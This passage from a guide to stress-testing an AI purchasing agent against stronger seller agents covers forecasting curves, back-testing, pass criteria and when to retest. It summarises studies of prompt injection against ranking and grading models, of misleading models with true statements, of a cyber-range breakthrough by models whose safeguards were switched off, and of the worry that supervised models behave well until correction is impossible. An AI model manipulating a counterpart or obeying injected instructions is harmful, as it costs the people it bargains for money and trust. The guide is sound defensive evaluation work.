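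The maker should therefore record what the agent agrees to or attempts, as well as what it completes. The maker can also help the weakened agent with the mechanical steps, for instance by giving it a tool that fills in the form. Whether the agent completes the harm then depends mainly on its judgement.

### Misleading use of true information

A better reasoner can also draw more conclusions from a hint, including wrong ones. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) tested whether one added sentence could mislead models that had answered medical or cybersecurity questions correctly. The sentence was meant to state a true relation between facts but suggest the wrong inference. Larger models answered more of the medical questions correctly but were at least as easy to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 models were 21 to 28 percentage points more susceptible than Qwen2.5 models at each of three sizes.

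This matters for the purchasing agent because a seller can mislead it without lying. For example, a seller could truthfully say that a rival has raised its prices twice this year, and so suggest a shortage that doesn't exist. A test that counts only the false claims the agent accepts would miss this. The maker should also record cases in which the agent draws a false conclusion from a true statement.

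*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank search results and found that larger models were generally easier to sway with hidden instructions. The increase was steady in the Gemma 3 family and irregular in Qwen3. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models as graders. Persuasive wording influenced Llama 3.1 70B more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. But some of the smallest models were also very easy to influence, so susceptibility didn't consistently increase with size. The purchasing agent does a similar job to these rankers and graders when it compares suppliers' offers.

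### Which weaknesses to expect at full strength

Asking what the agent has to do for the harm to occur can help predict whether a weakness will carry over. If the agent has to make a mistake that a better model would avoid, such as an arithmetic error, the weakness will probably shrink. If it has to complete a difficult task, the weakness may grow. If the harm depends on whom the agent trusts, training matters more than general ability, so the weakness may persist until a developer deals with it.

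| Weakness | Likely change as agents improve | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mistakes and contracts that lose money | Shrinks | Liang and Xu's loss-making contracts, which flagship models never accepted |
| Giving in to pressure from a partner of fixed ability | Shrinks | Panfilov and colleagues, apart from four early Llama models |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | Persists across developers; shrinks in some families | Dziemian and colleagues; *INFUSE* |
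| Accepting another agent's wrong answer | Persists | Laustsen and Petersen |
| Relying on wrong or incomplete records | Persists, or shrinks slightly | Xu and colleagues |
| Carrying out harmful instructions with many steps | Grows until the agent can do every step | Liu and colleagues; Sun and Zhang |
| Drawing false conclusions from true statements | Persists or grows | *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* |

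The second row assumes the partner stays the same, but next year's sellers will improve too, so the maker can't count on that weakness shrinking. Most of the evidence in the other rows comes from attacks and exam questions, and only the first row's evidence comes from bargaining. The table is a starting point for deciding what to check.

### Repeating the test at one gap and several levels

The direct way to check the gap-only assumption is to make both agents more capable while keeping the gap between them constant. The maker could use the following pairs, with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

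| Buyer | Seller | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (134.3) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | Claude Opus 5, weakened to about 159 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 (161.6) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | 12.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (134.3) | Claude Opus 5 (161.6) | 27.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | 27.1 |

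The first three pairs have a gap of about 12 points, and the third includes the agent under test at full strength. The last two have a gap of about 27 points, close to the gap the maker expects after a year at the current rate of progress. There is no third pair at that gap because it would need a seller more capable than today's best model.

Each pair should negotiate the same contracts with the same instructions. Each buyer should also face the neutral script, so the maker can exclude any pair whose buyer can't do the job. With 400 negotiations per pair and exploitation rates around 40%, the maker has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points between two levels.

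The maker can then fit the log-odds of exploitation to both the gap and the buyer's level:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = a + k × gap + c × level

If only the gap matters, c is zero. If c is positive, exploitation becomes more common as both agents improve, and the weakened-agent test understates the danger. If c is negative, the test overstates it. An estimate near zero is reassuring only if its interval is narrow, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

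The older models in the table also had different safety training, so a change between levels might come entirely from that training and not from ability. To check, the maker can repeat the exercise with several sizes of one open-weight family from a single generation, or with several effort levels of one model. Ability is the more likely cause if exploitation rises with level in both the original exercise and the repeat, while training is more likely if it rises only across generations.

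Fitting each weakness separately is also important. Suppose that at the lowest level the seller exploits the buyer's poor arithmetic in 25% of negotiations and misleads it with true statements in 5%, and that at the highest level it does so in 10% and 20%. If the two never coincide, the total is 30% at both levels, so the gap-only assumption would appear to hold even though the first weakness has shrunk by more than half and the second has quadrupled. A fix aimed at the weakened agent's arithmetic would do little for the full-strength agent.

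Finally, the maker can take individual offers and messages that worked on a weaker buyer and replay each one several times to every stronger buyer. This shows which weaknesses recur, which a comparison of rates can't do. The maker should also let the frontier seller look for new weaknesses in the full-strength agent, because a replay can only find those that the weaker buyer already had.

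## Forecasting from the results and deciding what a pass means

Replaying old tricks shows which weaknesses the full-strength purchasing agent has today. The furniture maker also needs to estimate how often sellers will exploit the agent by the end of its service and decide what to do about it.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the maker runs four buyers against the same frontier seller, with 400 negotiations each. One buyer is the maker's own software running on the frontier model, so it faces no gap. The full-strength purchasing agent is 100 Elo points below the seller, and two weakened versions are 200 and 300 points below. Any weaker version fails even with the neutral script, so 300 points is the widest gap the maker can test. But the maker expects the frontier to gain 200 points a year and wants to keep the agent for two years, which would widen the gap to 500 points.

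| Gap in Elo points | Failure rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 100 | 17% | −1.59 |
| 200 | 27% | −0.99 |
| 300 | 40% | −0.41 |

Each extra 100 points adds about 0.6 to the log-odds, so the results lie close to a straight line:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = −2.19 + 0.597 × (gap / 100)

At a gap of 500, the right-hand side is 0.79, and R is 1 / (1 + e^−0.79), or about 69%.

### How far the forecast can move

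Other curves fit the same four results almost as well and give different forecasts.

| Curve | Largest miss at the tested gaps | Forecast at a gap of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log-odds | 0.1 points | 69% |
| Straight line in percentage points | 1.5 points | 59% |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 60% | 1.1 points | 54% |
| Rate multiplied by 1.59 for every 100 points | 1.4 points | 104% |

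The last forecast is impossible, but you can't tell that from the results in the tested range. With 400 negotiations, the standard error of each failure rate is between 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone could explain any of these misses. The maker therefore has to choose a curve for some reason other than fit. Log-odds at least keep the rate between 0% and 100%. A curve that levels off makes sense if something outside the agent, such as a bank that blocks unusual payments, would stop some of the losses no matter how capable the seller was.

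Even if the log-odds line is right, sampling error leaves a 95% interval of about 60% to 76% at a gap of 500, compared with 36% to 44% at 300. The interval would be wider if many of the negotiations used the same few contracts.

The forecast also depends on the drift with absolute level derived earlier. The line describes a buyer 500 points below today's seller, but the agent under test will be 400 points more capable than that buyer. If each 100 points of level adds 0.1 to the log-odds of exploitation, the forecast rises from 69% to 77%. If it subtracts 0.1, the forecast falls to 60%. The line gives 55% if the frontier moves more slowly than expected and the gap ends up at 400 points, and 80% if it moves more quickly and the gap ends up at 600.

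The maker can therefore say only that sellers would exploit the agent in between half and four fifths of negotiations, and the true range is wider because several of these errors could occur together. That may still be enough to make a decision. If the maker decided beforehand that it could tolerate exploitation in 20% of negotiations, every version of the forecast is far over the limit.

It is safer to forecast when the failure rate will reach the 20% limit. The log-odds line crosses that limit at a gap of 135 points, and the four curves cross it between 115 and 143. These estimates are close because the crossing lies inside the tested range. The agent already faces a gap of 100 points, so if the gap grows by 200 points a year, the agent will reach the limit in about one to two and a half months. Sampling error adds about 20 points of uncertainty either way, so the agent may already be over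 the limit.

### Back-testing

Back-testing compares a forecast with what happened. The maker freezes its forecast, waits for the next frontier model, runs the full-strength agent against it and checks the failure rate. If the new model is 80 points stronger than the old one, the agent faces a gap of 180 points, for which the line gives a failure rate of 25%. Over 400 negotiations, the measured rate should fall between about 20% and 30% if the forecast is right. If it is 36%, the maker should read the transcripts before refitting the line, because the new seller may be doing something that the old one did not.

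Freezing means fixing the contracts, both sides' instructions, the grader, the ability scale and the curve. It also means fixing which future model will count, or the maker could skip an inconvenient one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows how to do this in research where people could otherwise get the result they want by trying different language models and settings. The study tested 14 existing models, then registered its full protocol on March 25, 2026, with rules for which later models would be eligible. Six qualified. The first, Grok 4.20, served as the confirmatory test and the other five as follow-ups.

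One short step is weak evidence about a forecast that reaches 400 points ahead. The maker can test longer steps now by using past model generations. It can pretend the date is September 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had Anthropic's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and use that model as both the buyer under test and the frontier seller. It weakens the buyer in stages, plots the curve and writes down a forecast. Then it runs the full-strength Sonnet 4.5 buyer against Claude Opus 5, which is 15 points ahead, and Claude Fable 5.2, which is 27 points ahead.

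Someone who has watched Fable 5.2 negotiate may unconsciously pick contracts or a curve that make the forecast match its results. The forecaster should therefore not see the newer models' results, and the contracts should be new, in case the newer models were trained on the old ones.

Nobody seems to have published a back-test of a forecast made with weakened agents. Panfilov and colleagues' check on newer reasoning models is related, but it covered attackers weaker than their targets. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, back-tested forecasts of benchmark scores. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then fitted each forecasting method to the oldest group to predict the second, to the two oldest to predict the third, and so on.

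For the most capable models of each period, predicting scores directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points (root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight). Predicting an Elo rating from the date, and then the score from the rating, reduced the error to 9.5 points. Using a summary of other benchmark scores instead of Elo reduced it to 8.2. These results give some support to estimating the capability gap before the failure rate. But an intermediate step doesn't always help. Predicting Elo from training compute, and then the score from Elo, gave an error of 19.7 points, compared with 11.9 when predicting the score directly from compute. All these error figures are rough estimates because few models were at the frontier in each period.

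Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that in January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified with simple agent software and 87% with the best software available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored about 33% with their simple software and 62% with the best public version. Forecasters should therefore state what software they assume next year's sellers will have.

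### Strategies that no present model has

Even a good back-test can't rule out that next year's seller will use strategies that no present model has. Weakening the buyer makes it fall for more of the tricks that today's sellers use, but it doesn't give the sellers any new ones. Suppose a future seller finds that a certain order of clauses makes models like Claude Opus 5 misread the total price. Handicapping the buyer today won't expose that weakness, because no seller in the test will try that order.

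Sandwiching has met a similar objection. Critics argue that a supervision method may work in an experiment only because of conditions that later disappear. The model may be too weak to understand its supervisors' psychology in detail, it may not be trying hard to find answers that fool them, and its actions may not yet have changed the world it works in. Warning signs could also vanish once a model is capable enough to hide them. The critics think such experiments can still be useful, but they want researchers to list the experimental conditions that the result might depend on.

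Defenders of sandwiching reply that if a method works in several fields and for people with different levels of ability, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when models go from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. They also expect serious deception to appear first in milder forms, which researchers can study while the stakes are low.

That debate concerns people overseeing an AI system that is supposed to work for them. The central fear is that the system will behave well until its supervisors can no longer correct it. A supplier's agent has no reason to wait, since it is openly on the other side and profits from each contract. The maker can also cancel orders, replace its agent and test again, which would not help people who had lost control of the system they were supervising.

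The rest of the argument does apply to agents that meet other agents. Results that hold at several absolute levels are decent evidence about a seller slightly more capable than today's best, but much weaker evidence about one 400 Elo points ahead. New tricks may well appear first in clumsy versions, so the maker should look through the transcripts for both tactics that worked and tactics that almost did.

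### When an ability appears abruptly

A forecast also goes wrong if an ability jumps between one model and the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a jump on Zero Energy, a cyber range in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had passed a security review and the testers had not planted a way in. They had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

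*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Fitting a curve to earlier results would not have helped predict this, because those results were all zeros and showed no trend to extrapolate.

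Part of the abruptness comes from scoring the whole attack as a success or a failure, because a moderate improvement at each step can then produce a large jump in the overall success rate. If an attack takes ten steps and a model completes each one 70% of the time, it finishes the attack in 3% of attempts. If it completes each step 95% of the time, it finishes in 60% of attempts.

Graded tests of the same models fit this explanation, because they show large gains but no jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report from the AI security company Irregular, found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges in one set, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%. The success rate rose from 15% to 30% on the medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

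An earlier range shows the difference within a single test. In AISI's runs of The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting only finished attacks would have shown no progress before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps on average.

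These tests set a model against a network rather than another agent, but a seller may also need several steps to exploit a buyer. It might have to learn the buyer's price limit, talk it out of asking a rival for a quote, and then get it to sign before it checks the freight table. The maker should record how far each attempt gets. If today's sellers regularly manage the first two steps but fail at the third, a failure rate of zero for the buyer is not very reassuring.

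### Safe with the reference agent and unsafe with each other

The maker's agent will also meet agents that nobody has tested it with, including some no more capable than today's frontier models. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) studies when a test against a few published reference agents can guarantee that independently built agents will be safe together. In its simplest example, agents are points in a plane, and two agents are safe together if they are no more than a fixed distance apart.

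If that distance is 10 metres and a single reference agent is at the centre, agents 8 metres to its left and 8 metres to its right are both safe with it. But they are 16 metres apart, so they are unsafe with each other, although both passed the same test.

Li and colleagues therefore use a stricter standard. An agent is future-proof if it is safe with the reference agents and would remain safe alongside any group that is also safe with those reference agents. With one reference agent, only a point at the same position as that agent qualifies. Any other point would be too far from some possible partner on the opposite side of the reference agent.

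Adding reference agents makes the ordinary test harder to pass but lets more agents qualify as future-proof. The arithmetic is easiest when all the points lie on one line, with positions in metres.

| Reference agents at | Safe with all the reference agents | Future-proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | 0 only |
| 0 and 6 | −4 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The second reference agent rules out some of the partners that could have caused trouble, so each remaining agent must be safe with fewer possible partners. In the last row, every agent that passes the ordinary test is future-proof.

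The reason is that reference agents can commit everyone to a convention. Cars are safe with each other if they all keep to the same side of the road, whether left or right. Li and colleagues also simulated warehouse robots with 256 different rules for giving way. Thirty-eight of these designs worked well with copies of themselves, but no group of compatible designs had more than five members. Adding a second reference robot to the first made either two or five designs future-proof, depending on which robot they added.

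Bargaining agents have conventions too. Suppose the purchasing agent always waits for the seller to name a price, and one supplier's agent always waits for the buyer. Each does well with a frontier model that is willing to name a price first, but the two never reach a deal with each other because neither will start. The maker should therefore test against several reference sellers that differ in habits as well as strength.

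The mathematical guarantee assumes a fixed set of possible agents, so it doesn't extend to next year's market. Li and colleagues note that new designs can only shrink the set of future-proof agents unless someone also adds reference agents. The guarantee also covers only partners that meet the same standard, and a dishonest supplier has no reason to meet it. In the warehouse simulation, recording only collisions and delays was often too little to identify any future-proof robot, so Li and colleagues suggest recording the robots' full paths. This gives the maker another reason to keep whole transcripts instead of just prices.

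### What counts as a pass

A pass should mean that the entire 95% interval for the failure rate is below the limit. With a limit of 20%, the full-strength agent's observed failure rate of 17% is not a pass, because 400 negotiations leave an interval of about 13% to 21%. At 16%, the interval would end just below the limit.

Rare failures need separate treatment. If 400 negotiations produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean 150 bad contracts a year for a firm that places 20,000 orders annually. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues that gives every test case a risk score for how close it came to failure. A line fitted to the highest scores then predicts the worst case in a much larger deployment. For the maker, the score might be how close the agent came to stating its price limit.

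The method can't work if ordinary cases contain little information about rare ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* reports that further training can make a model's worst failures much easier to forecast, with little or no loss of safety or usefulness. But no such score can reveal a trick that the test doesn't include.

| Result | What it means | What the maker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength agent fails with today's frontier model | Suppliers can already exploit it | Withhold the power to sign contracts until a repaired version passes |
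| Full-strength agent passes; weakened agents fail at the expected gap | Exploitation will probably become too common during its service | Shorten the service life, lower the spending limit or have a person approve contracts |
| Mixed: results depend on the handicap, the seller or the type of contract | Something besides the capability gap matters | Plan for the higher rate and keep the agent away from the affected contracts until the cause is clear |
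| Weakened agents fail about as often with the neutral script | The handicap is too severe | Make no forecast; use a milder handicap |
| Few failures, but the seller often refuses or holds back | The agent has not faced a serious attempt | Repeat with another developer's model and a cheating script |
| All versions pass, at every gap up to the expected one | Today's tactics rarely work at those gaps | Deploy until the retest date and keep checking contracts |

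If the maker repairs the agent after a failure, the maker should retest it with new contracts, because a pass on the old ones may show only that the agent has learned to handle them.

The maker's report should give the exact models, software and effort settings, the ability scale with its uncertainty, and the number of runs and failures in every pairing. It should also show the forecast under at least two curves and how often the seller refused. As the critics of sandwiching recommend, it should list the conditions the result may depend on. In this test, those conditions might be that sellers had no record of earlier negotiations with the agent, that each contract covered a single order, and that no seller had practised against the agent beforehand.

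### When to test again

A pass should have an expiry date. Before that date, any of these events should trigger a new test:

- A new frontier model widens the gap beyond the range in which the agent passed, or scores well above the trend used in the forecast.
- A back-test falls outside the forecast interval.
- The maker changes the agent's model, software, tools or spending limit.
- The agent starts to negotiate a new kind of contract, or a major supplier switches to another developer's model.
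- A real contract goes wrong in a way that the test never produced, or someone publishes a tactic that works on similar agents.

A small change may need only part of the test. After a new frontier model comes out, the maker can first run the full-strength agent against it on the frozen contracts, which also serves as the next back-test. If the result matches the forecast, the maker can keep the existing curve and adjust the expiry date to the new gap. If it doesn't, the maker should lower the agent's spending limit while repeating the whole ladder of weakened agents with the new model as the seller.
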